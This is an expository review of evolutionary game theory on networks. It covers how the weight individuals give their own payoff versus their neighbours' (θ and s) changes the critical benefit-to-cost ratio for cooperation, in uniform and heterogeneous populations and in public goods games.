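# Heterogeneous update rules in evolutionary games: when individuals weigh personal and social information differently

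## Background: cooperation on networks and the rules by which players change strategy

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviours spread through a population when successful individuals are imitated or leave more offspring. One of its oldest problems is cooperation, here meaning accepting a loss so that someone else gains. Suppose two cooperators have the same neighbours and can see that some of them do well by not cooperating. One trusts their own record and keeps cooperating, while the other copies a neighbour. Most models in the field cannot show whether this difference matters for the group, because they assume that everyone revises their behaviour by the same rule. That simplification is harmless if the difference averages out, but otherwise these models may give the wrong answer about when cooperation spreads.

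### The donation game on a network

The usual test case is the donation game. A cooperator pays a cost c to give a neighbour a benefit b, where b is larger than c. A defector pays and gives nothing. When two people meet, the person choosing the row earns:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | b − c | −c |
| **Defect** | b | 0 |

Defecting earns a player c more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. Yet two cooperators earn b − c each while two defectors earn nothing, so the game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In a well-mixed population, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, defectors always earn more on average and cooperators die out.

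Each person on a network occupies a node and plays the game only with their neighbours, the people they are linked to. A person's degree, d, is their number of neighbours. Everyone has the same degree in a regular network. In a scale-free network, a few hubs hold many of the links and most people have only a handful. People also copy their neighbours, so those who imitate a cooperator end up next to one, and some of the benefit that cooperators provide returns to cooperators. The theory of cooperation on networks largely concerns when that local return outweighs the cost of cooperating.

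Most recent work averages a player's payoffs over its neighbours. A cooperator earns b times the share of its neighbours who cooperate, minus c, and a defector earns the same without the minus c. The alternative is to add the payoffs up, so that c is subtracted fifty times for a cooperating hub with fifty neighbours. McAvoy and Allen, in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019), point out that the two conventions differ only by a constant factor on a regular network. On a network with hubs they give different formulas, so results about hubs depend on which convention the modeller chose.

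### Selection, chance and the critical ratio

Payoffs influence copying through fitness, commonly defined as F = exp(δ × payoff). The intensity of selection, δ, sets how strongly payoffs affect fitness. At δ = 0.01, a payoff advantage of 1 makes a person about one per cent more likely to be copied. Some authors use 1 + δ × payoff instead, which is nearly equal when δ is small.

Nearly all the exact results hold for weak selection, the limit in which δ is close to zero. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) justifies this assumption on the grounds that the game is only one of many things that contribute to an individual's success. A less principled reason is that weak selection makes the mathematics tractable. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) notes that, for selection of arbitrary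 strength, no efficient general method for finding the winning strategy can exist unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The paper's weak-selection results stayed accurate in simulations where cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5 per cent, a figure taken from measurements on yeast. People choosing between cooperation and defection may respond more strongly to payoffs, so theorems that assume weak selection may not apply to them.

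When δ is exactly zero, payoffs have no effect and strategies spread by chance alone, which is called neutral drift. If a single cooperator starts at a random spot among N − 1 defectors and individuals keep copying one another, everyone eventually has the same strategy. The probability that this strategy is cooperation, called the fixation probability, is 1/N under neutral drift. Selection favours cooperation if a lone cooperator takes over a population of defectors more often than a lone defector takes over a population of cooperators. Under weak selection, for the copying rules considered here, this is equivalent to a lone cooperator's fixation probability exceeding 1/N. In a population of 100, selection can therefore favour cooperation even when a lone cooperator fails to take over almost 99 times in 100.

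For the donation game, the condition for selection to favour cooperation always reduces to αb > βc, where β is positive and both α and β depend on the network and the copying rule. When α is also positive, selection favours cooperation if b/c exceeds β/α, which is called the critical ratio and written (b/c)*. The lower this ratio, the smaller the benefit needed for a given cost. When α is zero, the ratio is infinite and no benefit is large enough.

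When α is negative, so is the critical ratio. No positive benefit b can then satisfy the inequality, so selection never favours cooperation. A negative b, which is a harm, can satisfy it, so selection can favour spite, which means harming one's neighbours at a cost to oneself. Spite can spread only because success is relative, and the harm usually has to be large. Under pairwise comparison, one of the classical copying rules, the critical ratio on a regular network is 1 − N. In a population of 100 it is −99, so selection favours a spiteful act with a cost of 1 only if it does more than 99 in harm. In practice, defection wins when the ratio is large and negative.

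The critical ratio marks where selection starts to help cooperators, but it does not measure how much selection helps them. McAvoy and Allen constructed two networks of 50 individuals in which the one with the higher critical ratio still gave a lone cooperator the bigger boost when b was 10 and c was 1. Most of the literature nevertheless ranks networks and copying rules by this one number.

### Three classical rules, worked through

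An update rule specifies how a person decides whether to keep a strategy or adopt another. Under all three classical imitation rules, a randomly chosen person reconsiders their strategy, but the rules differ in whose results that person compares.

Suppose the focal player, who is revising their strategy, is a cooperator on a network where everyone has three neighbours, and let b = 3 and c = 1. One of the focal player's neighbours cooperates, so the focal player earns 3 × 1/3 − 1 = 0. The first neighbour is a defector with two cooperators around it, and earns 2. The second, also a defector, and the third, the cooperator, each earn 1. We use δ = 0.1 to make the effect visible, although this is rather strong for "weak" selection. The focal player then has fitness 1, and the neighbours have about 1.22, 1.11 and 1.11.

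Under death-birth updating, the focal player replaces its strategy with a neighbour's, choosing each neighbour with probability proportional to its fitness. The name comes from biology, where an individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the vacancy, but the rule works equally well for a person who has decided to change strategy and looks for someone to copy. Here the focal player copies the defector with the highest payoff 36 per cent of the time and each of the others 32 per cent.

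Under imitation updating, the player joins its neighbours in the same lottery and keeps its strategy if it draws itself. Each of the four is drawn with probability proportional to its fitness. The player has the lowest payoff of the four, so it draws itself a little less than a quarter of the time, about 23 per cent.

In pairwise comparison, the player picks one neighbour at random and adopts that neighbour's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−δ × difference)), where the difference is the neighbour's payoff minus the player's. The probability is 55 per cent if the player picks the defector who earns 2, and 52.5 per cent if it picks either of the others.

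| Rule | Whose results count | θ | s | Chance of turning to defection | Same chance under neutral drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | All three neighbours | 0 | 3 | 67.8% | 66.7% |
| Imitation | All three neighbours and oneself | 1/4 | 3 | 52.5% | 50.0% |
| Pairwise comparison | One neighbour and oneself | 1/2 | 1 | 35.8% | 33.3% |

The large differences down the fifth column come mostly from how readily a player changes strategy, and they would remain if payoffs had no effect. The effect of selection is the small gap between the last two columns, which is about 1.1 percentage points for death-birth and 2.5 for each of the other two rules. The gap is larger under those two rules because the player's own poor result of 0 counts against its present strategy.

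The columns headed θ and s come from Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information*, who noticed that the classical rules differ in only two respects. They separate personal information, meaning one's own strategy and payoff, from social information, meaning the strategies and payoffs of neighbours. The amount of social information, s, is the number of neighbours a person consults at one revision, drawn at random from all d of them. The personal information weight, θ, is how much the person's own result counts in the comparison, from 0 up to but not including 1. A player i who has consulted s neighbours copies a particular one of them, j, with probability

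(1 − θ) F_j / [ (1 − θ) × (total fitness of the s neighbours) + θ × s × F_i ]

and otherwise stays as it is. Setting θ = 0 and s = d removes the player's own fitness F_i and leaves death-birth. With θ = 1/(d + 1) and s = d everyone in the comparison gets equal weight, which is imitation. With θ = 1/2 and s = 1 the expression shrinks to F_j/(F_j + F_i), and dividing top and bottom by F_j turns that into the pairwise-comparison formula above. If θ = 0 and s = 1 the player copies a random neighbour no matter what anyone earned, so the outcome is neutral drift at any δ.

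When all payoffs are equal, a player keeps their current strategy with probability exactly θ. The parameter therefore both gives weight to the player's own payoff and makes the player slower to change. Under weak selection, the second effect is much more visible in any single decision. If the two people from the opening have the payoffs of the worked example and both consult all three neighbours, the one who copies (θ = 0) switches to defection 68 per cent of the time, while the one who trusts their own payoff (θ = 0.8) does so 15 per cent of the time, even though that payoff is the lowest of the four. Personal information here is only the payoff from the current round and includes no memory of earlier ones.

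### The puzzle of the rules

The three rules lead to different outcomes, although all are reasonable descriptions of somebody learning from others. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that selection favours cooperation under death-birth updating when b/c exceeds the number of neighbours, d. Under imitation updating the threshold is d + 2. They also examined birth-death updating, in which an individual reproduces in proportion to fitness and its offspring replaces a random neighbour, and found that selection never favours cooperation, whatever the value of b/c. In *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006) showed that under weak selection pairwise comparison leads to the same equation as birth-death updating. In their equations for very large regular networks, the share of cooperators rises or falls with the sign of b − dc under death-birth updating and of b − (d + 2)c under imitation.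 Under pairwise comparison the corresponding term is −c, which does not depend on b.

A ring in which each person has two neighbours shows how this happens. A long block of cooperators sits next to a long block of defectors, again with b = 3 and c = 1. A cooperator inside its block earns 2, and one at the edge earns 0.5. The defector at the edge earns 1.5 because it has one cooperating neighbour, and defectors further in earn 0. Only the two people where the blocks meet can change strategy, since everyone else has neighbours who share their strategy.

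Pairwise comparison considers only the scores of the neighbouring cooperator and defector, which are 0.5 and 1.5. Raising the benefit b doesn't let the cooperator catch up, because each player has exactly one cooperating neighbour and only the cooperator gives up payoff to help others. At b = 100, the cooperator scores 49 and the defector 50.

Under death-birth updating, a player who revises ignores its own payoff. The edge defector chooses between the edge cooperator, with 0.5, and the defector on its other side, with 0. The edge cooperator chooses between a cooperator with 2 and the edge defector with 1.5. Cooperation has the better odds in both cases, so the block tends to grow, as it does whenever b/c is above 2. Under imitation, the player also considers its own payoff. The edge defector now compares the cooperator's 0.5 with its own 1.5 and the other defector's 0. The cooperator's payoff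 is below the average of the three, and the block tends to shrink. It tends to grow only when b/c is above 4.

Wang and colleagues distinguish first-order competition, which is between direct neighbours, from second-order competition, in which two individuals compete to convert a neighbour they share. A cooperator is at a disadvantage in first-order competition because its rival benefits from its cooperation. In second-order competition, its rival is two steps away and receives nothing from it. Ohtsuki and colleagues estimated that, on regular networks of higher degree, a cooperator in second-order competition has on average one more cooperating neighbour than its rival. This neighbour provides one extra benefit b, while the cooperator bears a cost c for each of its d neighbours, which gives the rule b/c > d.

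They derived the rule by pair approximation, a method that tracks how often neighbouring pairs share a strategy and neglects longer-range patterns. They then checked it against simulations of 100 and 500 individuals, with a million runs for each estimate. The agreement was good, though the rule turned out to be necessary but not sufficient, and the fit was worse where degrees varied. Allen and colleagues later calculated the exact critical ratio under death-birth updating for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 individuals. The ratio was positive for 71 per cent of the networks, and every positive value was higher than the average degree. On the rest, selection could not favour cooperation even under the most favourable of the classical rules. A star, in which every other individual is linked only to a central hub, has an infinite critical ratio.

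Whether cooperation was possible on a regular network could therefore depend on which of two plausible accounts of copying a theorist chose, and for years that choice was mostly a matter of convention. In *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* (2026), Lin, Yang and colleagues complained that researchers had studied the effects of network structure extensively but still examined update rules mainly as isolated models. One way to connect the classical rules is to place them on common scales of θ and s, so that a single formula for the critical ratio can cover them and everything between them. Each rule is then a pair of numbers, and an obvious next step is to let the pair differ between individuals.

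### How individuals can differ

The two people in the opening example differ in θ, since they can give their own results different weights even when they see the same things. People can also differ in s, as when one person asks a single colleague before changing course and another asks the whole office. Wang (2026), in *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation*, allows both differences in a model called heterogeneous imitation, which gives every individual i its own θ_i and s_i and otherwise uses the copying formula above. Wang's motivating example is a social network of celebrities, who have access to different amounts of information and differ in how open they are to changing their behavior.

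Older models already included some variation of this kind unintentionally. Under death-birth updating, a person consults all their neighbours, so on a scale-free network a hub might consult fifty people and someone at the periphery two. In that case s varies by a factor of 25 even though everyone follows the same rule. Under imitation updating, θ also varies because it equals 1/(d + 1), so hubs give their own results the least weight. A common rule guarantees common values of θ and s only on a regular network, where all degrees are equal, so the effect of varied rules is easiest to isolate there.

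A third difference is how often people revise. Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly heterogeneous networks facilitate the emergence of collective cooperation*, keep one copying rule for everybody but give each individual i a personal rate λ_i, so some reconsider many times while others reconsider once. A low revision rate can have a similar effect to a high θ. Someone with θ = 0.8 who revises every day will, if payoffs are equal, copy a neighbour about as often as someone with θ = 0 who revises every fifth day. The two are not interchangeable, because only the first person's own payoff enters the comparison.

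In the models with a parameter s, a person consults a new random sample of s neighbours at each revision, so over many revisions they consult all of their neighbours. A person who can only ever observe the same two of their ten neighbours also has s = 2, but they will never copy the other eight, even though they play with them. Representing this case requires two networks, one for playing and one for copying, and Allen and colleagues' method can accommodate this extension.

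Finally, people may follow rules of different kinds. Wang notes that a few earlier studies mixed two or three update rules in one population, in some cases letting the rules evolve together with the strategies. Such a mixture can include rules that do not involve imitation, such as aspiration learning, under which a person changes strategy when their payoff falls below a personal standard, without looking at anyone else. No setting of θ and s reproduces this behaviour, because an imitator can only adopt a strategy that a neighbour already uses, while a dissatisfied defector using aspiration learning may start to cooperate even when no neighbour does.

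## Mathematical results when everyone uses the same mix of information

For populations in which everyone has the same θ and s, Wang and colleagues derived an exact formula for the critical ratio on regular networks under weak selection. The formula covers all three classical rules and is the baseline for comparison with populations whose members differ.

### The critical ratio on a regular network

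The update rule enters the formula only through two weights, one for each kind of competition:

K₁ = 2θ × s/d (first-order competition, between direct neighbours)

K₂ = (1 − θ) × (s − 1)/(d − 1) (second-order competition, between two people who share a neighbour)

With the terms rearranged to show these weights, the critical ratio is

(b/c)* = [ K₁(N − 1) + K₂(N − 2) ] / [ K₂(N/d − 2) − K₁ ]

Direct neighbours compete only if people take their own payoffs into account when they revise, so K₁ is proportional to θ. The fraction s/d is the chance that a person consults one particular neighbour. The factor of 2 is there because a cooperator competes with a neighbour both when the cooperator revises and when the neighbour does. In each case, the one revising weighs its own payoff against the other's.

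Second-order competition depends on the remaining weight, 1 − θ, and occurs only when an individual consults both rivals in the same revision. If one rival is in the sample, the other is also in it with probability (s − 1)/(d − 1). This probability is zero when s = 1, because the individual then consults only one role model.

The numerator contains the terms that multiply the cost c, and the denominator contains those that multiply the benefit b. First-order competition adds to the numerator and subtracts from the denominator, both of which raise the threshold. Second-order competition also adds to the numerator, but it is the only term that can make the denominator positive, and it can do so only if people have fewer than N/2 neighbours. When K₁ outweighs it in the denominator, the critical ratio is negative and no benefit is large enough.

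The table gives the results for 100 people with six neighbours each, and for a very large population with the same number of neighbours.

| θ | s | Second-order share of K₁ + K₂ | (b/c)*, N = 100 | (b/c)*, very large N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 6 | 100% | 6.68 | 6 |
| 1/7 | 6 | 75% | 9.1 | 8 |
| 1/4 | 3 | 55% | 13.0 | 11 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 38% | 20.2 | 16 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0% | −99 | never favoured |

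In the first row, people ignore their own payoffs (θ = 0), and the number of neighbours they consult does not affect the threshold as long as it is at least two. Only K₂ remains in the fraction, and it cancels. Consulting two neighbours instead of six reduces the strength of selection to 60 per cent, but it weakens the effects of the benefit and the cost equally.

The other rows give every piece of information equal weight, including a person's own payoff, so θ = 1/(s + 1). The second row is imitation updating and the last is pairwise comparison. In these rows, consulting more neighbours at each revision lowers the threshold, whereas having more neighbours to play with raises it, which is the older finding that large neighbourhoods make cooperation harder. The reduction from consulting one more neighbour shrinks quickly, from about 7 points between two and three neighbours to less than 1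 between five and six, and this matters once people differ in s.

In a very large population, the formula reduces to d divided by the second-order share. In the fourth row, the share is 3/8, so the threshold is 6 ÷ (3/8) = 16. Even at N = 100, the threshold depends on θ and s only through that share, so different habits can give the same threshold. For example, a population in which everyone consults two neighbours with θ = 1/3 has the same threshold as one in which everyone consults all six with θ = 5/11. The two populations still differ in how fast they change and how strongly selection acts. Wang and colleagues also showed that classical imitation with an adjusted weight on oneself cannot in general reproduce their copying probabilities, even under weak selection.

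Their simulations, with 100 people and δ = 0.01, matched the predicted thresholds. They also simulated networks in which the number of neighbours varied, with an average of six. When people ignored their own payoffs, the threshold was about 6.4 on small-world networks, which have mostly local links and some long-range ones, and about 7.2 on scale-free networks. On both, the amount of social information again had no effect at θ = 0, but more social information helped when people gave their own payoff equal weight.

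### Why comparison with direct neighbours hurts cooperators

Cooperators are at a disadvantage in first-order competition, where they compete with their direct neighbours, because those neighbours receive their benefits. Being in a cluster of cooperators does not help, since a direct neighbour is in much the same cluster. On average, a cooperator earns less than its direct neighbours, however large the benefit b is.

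A rival two steps away may be outside the cluster. If the cooperator wins and the shared neighbour starts to cooperate, the cooperator also receives benefits from that neighbour, so each win improves the cooperator's chances in the next comparison.

*Evolutionary Games on Isothermal Graphs* (2019) reports the same contrast between the two older biological rules, on networks where each individual's links have the same total weight. Under weak selection, the direction of change depends on the difference between an individual's payoff and the expected payoff two steps away for death-birth updating, or one step away for birth-death updating. In the model of Wang and colleagues, these two cases are the extremes, and θ and s determine where a population falls between them.

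### The derivation by random walks

The proof begins with neutral drift. When δ is tiny, the population passes through nearly the same arrangements of cooperators and defectors as it would by chance, and selection adds a slight push in each of them. Selection favours cooperation if the average push is towards cooperation. Wang and colleagues found that this average has the same sign as

K₁ × (u₀ − u₁) + K₂ × (u₀ − u₂)

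where u₀ is a cooperator's expected payoff and u₁ and u₂ are the expected payoffs of the people one and two random steps away from it.

Calculating these payoffs requires the probability that two people a given distance apart have the same strategy. The method finds this probability by tracing strategies back in time. A person copied their current strategy from a neighbour, who had copied it from one of their own neighbours, and so on. Under neutral drift, every source is a random neighbour, so the chain of sources is a random walk through the network. If two people's chains meet at some point in the past, both strategies came from the same source and must be the same. The longer the two walks take to meet on average, the less likely the two people are to have the same strategy.

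On a regular network these meeting times follow a simple rule. Take two people at the ends of a random walk of m steps, and let T(m) be the expected time until their chains meet. Let p(m) be the chance that a walk of m steps ends where it began. Then

T(m + 1) − T(m) = [ N × p(m) − 1 ] / (1 − θ)

A walk of no steps ends where it began, so p(0) = 1. A walk of one step cannot, so p(1) = 0. A walk of two steps returns only if the second step reverses the first, so p(2) = 1/d. Since a person's payoff depends only on their own strategy and their neighbours' strategies, these three values are enough. Apart from a common factor, the payoff differences are

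u₀ − u₁: −b − (N − 1)c

u₀ − u₂: (N/d − 2)b − (N − 2)c

The formula for the critical ratio comes from multiplying the first-order difference by K₁ and the second-order difference by K₂, adding them and solving for b/c. For 100 people with six neighbours, the first-order difference is −b − 99c and the second-order difference is about 14.7b − 98c. Because b has a much larger positive coefficient in the second expression than its negative coefficient in the first, selection can favour cooperation, for a large enough b, once second-order competition has more than about 6 per cent of the total weight.

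The common factor contains 1/(1 − θ) because people change strategy less often when θ is high. This lengthens every meeting time in the same proportion, so it cancels out of the threshold, but only because everyone is equally slow to change. In a uniform population, θ therefore affects the threshold only by shifting weight from second-order to first-order competition.

### How much weight on one's own payoff is too much

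A separate derivation confirms part of this result. Wang and Szolnoki (2023), in *Evolution of cooperation under a generalized death-birth process*, started from death-birth updating and gave the player who revises a weight of its own, which is the same as θ with s = d. Their threshold agrees exactly with that of Wang and colleagues. In a very large population it is

(b/c)* = d × (1 + θ)/(1 − θ)

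A weight of one half therefore triples the death-birth threshold, and a weight of 0.8 multiplies it by nine.

In a finite population the critical ratio rises faster with θ, up to a tipping point beyond which it is negative and no longer works as a threshold. Wang and Szolnoki located this point at θ = 1 − 2d/N, which is 0.88 for 100 people with six neighbours each. In that population the critical ratio is 6.68 at θ = 0, about 23 at θ = 0.5 and 133.5 at θ = 0.8. If everyone had θ = 0.8, like the more self-reliant person in the opening example, selection would favour cooperation only when the benefit was more than 133.5 times the cost. The tipping point moves towards 1 in larger populations, and is 0.98 on a square lattice of 400 people with four neighbours each.

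These results hold for weak selection. Wang and Szolnoki cite earlier simulations of structured populations and analyses of well-mixed ones in which a moderate weight on oneself helped cooperation. Several of those studies assumed much stronger selection, so personal information may harm cooperation only when selection is weak.

### Public goods games and the clustering exception

In a public goods game, people pay into a common pot instead of helping each neighbour separately. Wang and colleagues let each person host one game with all their neighbours, so somebody with d neighbours takes part in d + 1 groups of d + 1 people. A cooperator pays c into every pot. Each pot is multiplied by a factor r and divided equally among the group, including those who paid nothing. When r is below the group size, each unit paid in returns less than one unit to the payer, so defecting earns more. The critical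 multiplication factor r*, above which selection favours cooperation, replaces the critical ratio.

On ordinary lattices the earlier conclusion survives. Wang and Szolnoki (2023), in *Inertia in spatial public goods games under weak selection*, studied players who are reluctant to change strategy, which they modelled by inflating a player's own fitness when it revises. Their inertia parameter translates directly into θ. On a square lattice of 400 people with four neighbours each, and therefore groups of five, r* was as follows:

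| Equivalent θ | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **r*** | 3.68 | 4.00 | 4.66 | 4.98 |

Wang and Szolnoki attributed the effect to speed. In their simulations on a lattice of 10,000 people, players with little inertia had formed large blocks of cooperators after 100 rounds. Players with high inertia were still in small islands with long borders, where defectors could easily find someone to exploit. This explanation is doubtful, because two populations that change at different speeds are at different stages after the same number of rounds. Wang and Szolnoki also showed that inertia leaves the threshold unchanged under pairwise comparison, although it slows the population there too. The shift towards first-order competition accounts for both findings. With s = 1 all competition is already first-order, so extra weight on oneself cannot shift it further.

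Wang and colleagues did find an exception, which depends on clustering. The clustering coefficient, C, is the chance that two neighbours of the same person are also neighbours of each other. They proved that the effects of θ and s on r* change direction at

C* = (d² + d + 2 − 2N) / [ (N − 1)(d − 1) ]

Above C*, more weight on one's own payoff raises r* and more social information lowers it, as in the donation game. Below C*, both effects reverse, so cooperation has an easier time when people rely more on themselves and consult fewer others. (At θ = 0 the amount of social information again makes no difference.)

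The reason is that group games bring together people who share a neighbour, even if they are not neighbours themselves. They meet in the game that neighbour hosts, so a cooperator's contribution also benefits its second-order rival. This removes part of the advantage that second-order competition gave cooperators. Wang and colleagues argue that when there is little clustering, a cooperator's first-order and second-order neighbours barely overlap, and defectors can easily exploit cooperative clusters through the shared games. Cooperators then do better by keeping their strategy.

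Besides low clustering, the reversal requires people to have many neighbours for the size of the population, so that a cooperator's contributions spread over a large part of it. A clustering coefficient cannot be negative, so the reversal is possible only when C* is positive, which requires d² + d + 2 to exceed 2N. Each person therefore needs at least 14 neighbours in a population of 100 and at least 141 in a population of 10,000. The square lattice with four neighbours contains no triangles, so its clustering is zero, but C* for 400 people is −0.65 and the usual result holds. Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to sparse connections, which is hard to reconcile with their formula.

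The reversal also occurs only where the game is no longer a social dilemma. In a population of 100 people with 15 neighbours each, people play in groups of 16. If C is 0.5, r* rises from 12.6 at θ = 0 towards 18.9 as θ approaches 1. If C is 0, the reversal occurs, and r* falls from 19.5 towards 18.9. When r is above 16, each unit that a person contributes returns more than one unit to that person, so contributing is no longer a sacrifice. The same is true of every reversal, because the formula always puts r* above the group size when C is below C*. On networks with C below C*, selection therefore does not favour cooperation at any θ if r is below the group size. The reversal is mathematically sound, but it gives no reason to expect that self-reliance helps people out of a real social dilemma.

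### Groups and information diversity

Lin and colleagues used hypergraphs, networks in which a single link can join any number of people, to represent real groups, such as committees and clubs, that are not built around one member's acquaintances. In their basic model, everyone belongs to k groups of m members each and plays one game in every group. A person who revises their strategy picks some of these groups at random and consults q members in each, s people in total. They then copy one of the s people with probability proportional to fitness, ignoring their own payoff.

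The whole effect of this rule on cooperation depends on one number, which Lin and colleagues call information diversity. It is the chance that two of the consulted people, drawn at random, come from different groups:

D = (s − q)/(s − 1)

For the public goods game the critical multiplication factor in a large population is

r* = m/(kη) + m(k − 1)/k, where η = 1 + k(m − 1) / [ (1/D − 1)(k − 1)(m − 1) + 1 ]

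A higher D makes η larger and r* smaller. Personal information is included by adding the person who revises to the set of possible role models, on equal terms with the others. The only change to the result is that D becomes (s − q)/(s + 1), which is never higher than before. This person belongs to every group they have sampled, so pairing them with a consulted peer never gives two people from different groups, and including such pairs can only lower D.

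The table applies the formulas to people who belong to six groups of four.

| People consulted | D, own payoff ignored | r* | D, own payoff included | r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One from each of two groups | 1 | 3.37 | 1/3 | 3.76 |
| Two from each of two groups | 2/3 | 3.55 | 2/5 | 3.71 |
| All three others in all six groups | 15/17 | 3.43 | 15/19 | 3.48 |
| Two from a single group | 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |

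Competition at two distances also explains these numbers. Two people from the same group play in the same game, so a cooperator among them contributes to a pot that its rival shares. People from different groups usually don't play in the same game. When all the information comes from one group, r* equals the group size, and selection never favours cooperation while the game is a dilemma. The same is true of pairwise comparison, because the two people compared always share a group.

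Lin and colleagues point out that consulting just two people, one from each of two groups, gives the highest possible diversity. It does better than consulting everyone and takes much less effort. The last two columns show that this recommendation depends on ignoring one's own payoff. When that payoff is included, the same two-person sample has the second-worst threshold in the table, and consulting everyone has the best. More generally, Lin and colleagues found that once personal information counts, sampling more groups or more people per group never worsens the threshold.

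When every group has only two members, the hypergraph is an ordinary network and the two theories can be compared. Each neighbour then belongs to a different group, so D is 1 for any sample of two or more, which is why the amount of social information has no effect at θ = 0. When the person's own payoff is included, the formula of Lin and colleagues gives thresholds of 8, 11 and 16 for somebody who consults six, three or two of six neighbours, exactly matching the large-population values in the first table. Lin and colleagues used pair approximation, and its agreement with the exact random-walk method of Wang and colleagues is good evidence that the approximation works here.

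The ranking by diversity also applies beyond public goods games. Lin and colleagues studied hypergraphs where everyone belongs to the same number of groups and all groups are the same size. They proved that, on these hypergraphs, a rule with higher diversity favours cooperation in every multiplayer dilemma where a rule with lower diversity does, and in some others. Multiplayer dilemmas include games in which the benefit appears only when enough people contribute.

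The results for less regular hypergraphs come from simulations. Some of these hypergraphs were constructed with very unequal group sizes or memberships, and two came from real data, a network of senate committees with 257 nodes and a classification of pharmaceuticals with 237. Higher diversity lowered the threshold on all of them. In the public goods game on the hypergraph with unequal group sizes, r* was 11.6 per cent lower when people consulted two members in each of two groups instead of two members of one group. It is an open question whether the strict ranking across all dilemmas also holds on such networks, and pair approximation is least reliable where groups overlap heavily, as real ones often do.

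## Mathematical results when individuals differ but have equally many neighbours

Regular networks isolate the effect of individual differences in θ and s, because everyone has the same degree.

### Unequal amounts of social information

Wang and colleagues extended their model to unequal s, simulating 100 people with five neighbours each. In every version people consulted three neighbours on average, but the spread differed. The table shows how many people consulted each number of neighbours.

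| Neighbours consulted (s) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian | 6 | 20 | 48 | 20 | 6 |
| Uniform | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

When people ignored their own payoffs (θ = 0), the critical ratio was the same for all three distributions. When their own payoffs counted, the ratio was lowest for the homogeneous distribution, so variation in s made cooperation harder. The pattern was the same in the public goods game. Wang and colleagues describe personal information as determining whether variation in s matters.

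Both results follow from the formula for homogeneous populations with one small change. Dividing the formula's two competition weights by s/d does not change the critical ratio, but it removes s from the first-order weight K₁, which becomes 2θ. The second-order weight K₂ becomes (1 − θ) × d/(d − 1) × (1 − 1/s).

Now suppose that s differs between people. Under neutral drift this changes nothing, because a random member of a random sample is simply a random neighbour. Cooperators and defectors therefore form the same typical arrangements as before, with the same payoff differences. A person's s affects only how strongly that person's neighbours compete with one another to be copied. On a fully symmetric network, one that looks the same from every position, this competition involves the same average payoff difference wherever it takes place. The weights for the whole population are then

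K₁ = 2θ

K₂ = (1 − θ) × d/(d − 1) × the average of (1 − 1/s_i)

and they go into the old formula for the critical ratio. The general condition that Wang derived for heterogeneous imitation leads to the same weights. On a symmetric network it also makes no difference who consults many neighbours and who consults few, or whether the well-informed people live next to each other. On regular networks that are less symmetric, placement can matter somewhat, and the formula describes the average over random placements.

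The quantity 1 − 1/s is concave, so it rises more slowly as s grows. It is 0 for somebody who consults one neighbour, 2/3 for three and 4/5 for five. If one person goes from consulting three neighbours to one and another goes from three to five, the value falls by 2/3 for the first and rises by only 2/15 for the second. Any variation in s around a fixed mean therefore lowers the average of 1 − 1/s, which reduces the weight of second-order competition, the only kind that can help cooperators.

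The critical ratio depends on s through its harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average of 1/s), which gives small values more weight than the ordinary mean does. The Gaussian population has the same critical ratio as a population in which everyone consults 2.6 neighbours. For the uniform population, the equivalent number is 2.2.

The next table applies these weights to the three distributions, assuming that everyone has the same θ. Its figures were calculated from the published formula and do not appear in the article.

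| θ | Homogeneous | Gaussian | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 0.1 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| 0.25 | 10.3 | 10.7 | 11.5 |
| 0.5 | 21.5 | 23.0 | 25.9 |
| 0.8 | 125 | 147 | 203 |

The first row is constant because K₂ cancels at θ = 0, as it does in a homogeneous population. Variation still weakens selection at θ = 0, where payoffs affect the uniform population only about four-fifths as strongly as the homogeneous one.

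In the other rows, the damage grows with θ. The uniform distribution raises the critical ratio by about 5 per cent at θ = 0.1, 11 per cent at 0.25 and 63 per cent at 0.8. The article does not give the value of θ used in its simulations of this case, so they confirm the direction of the effect but not these sizes.

Wang and colleagues explain the effect by a different curvature, the diminishing benefit of consulting more neighbours when all information has equal weight. With five neighbours, the critical ratio of a homogeneous population is 15.6, 10.3, 8.6 and 7.8 for s = 2, 3, 4 and 5. People who consult fewer neighbours than average should therefore do more harm than people who consult more can offset.

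They offer this as an approximate intuition, and it predicts the right direction, but the critical ratio of a mixed population is not the average of the ratios of homogeneous ones. The argument also requires s to be above about 1.09, but both mixed distributions include people who consult only one neighbour (s = 1). A homogeneous population of such people has a ratio of −99. Averaging the five ratios for the uniform distribution gives about −11, which would mean selection never favours cooperation. Averaging the competition weights avoids this problem, because people with s = 1 add nothing to second-order competition.

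The same substitution works for the public goods game, but the effect is much smaller. For θ = 0.25, groups of six and a symmetric network without triangles, the critical multiplication factor r* rises from 5.41 for the homogeneous distribution to 5.48 for the uniform one.

In a later test of this effect, Wang searched for the best and worst ways of distributing a fixed total of social information on a scale-free network, then gave the same amounts to individuals on a regular network. Equal amounts did better there than either unequal distribution. In a broader scan of regular networks, Wang calls the differences between distributions insignificant. The two findings are compatible because unequal distributions do only slightly worse when θ is low or the spread is narrow.

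### Unequal weights on one's own payoff

Variation in θ is less harmful. Wang compared populations in which θ rose steadily across individuals, fell steadily, or was equal for everyone. On a regular network, the difference between the fixation probabilities of cooperation and defection was the same in all three cases at every benefit-to-cost ratio shown.

Part of this result is true by construction. Wang ordered people by degree before assigning the θ values, but that order is arbitrary when all degrees are equal, so the rising and falling sequences are two placements of the same numbers. The comparison with equal θ is more informative because it shows that spread in θ does no visible harm.

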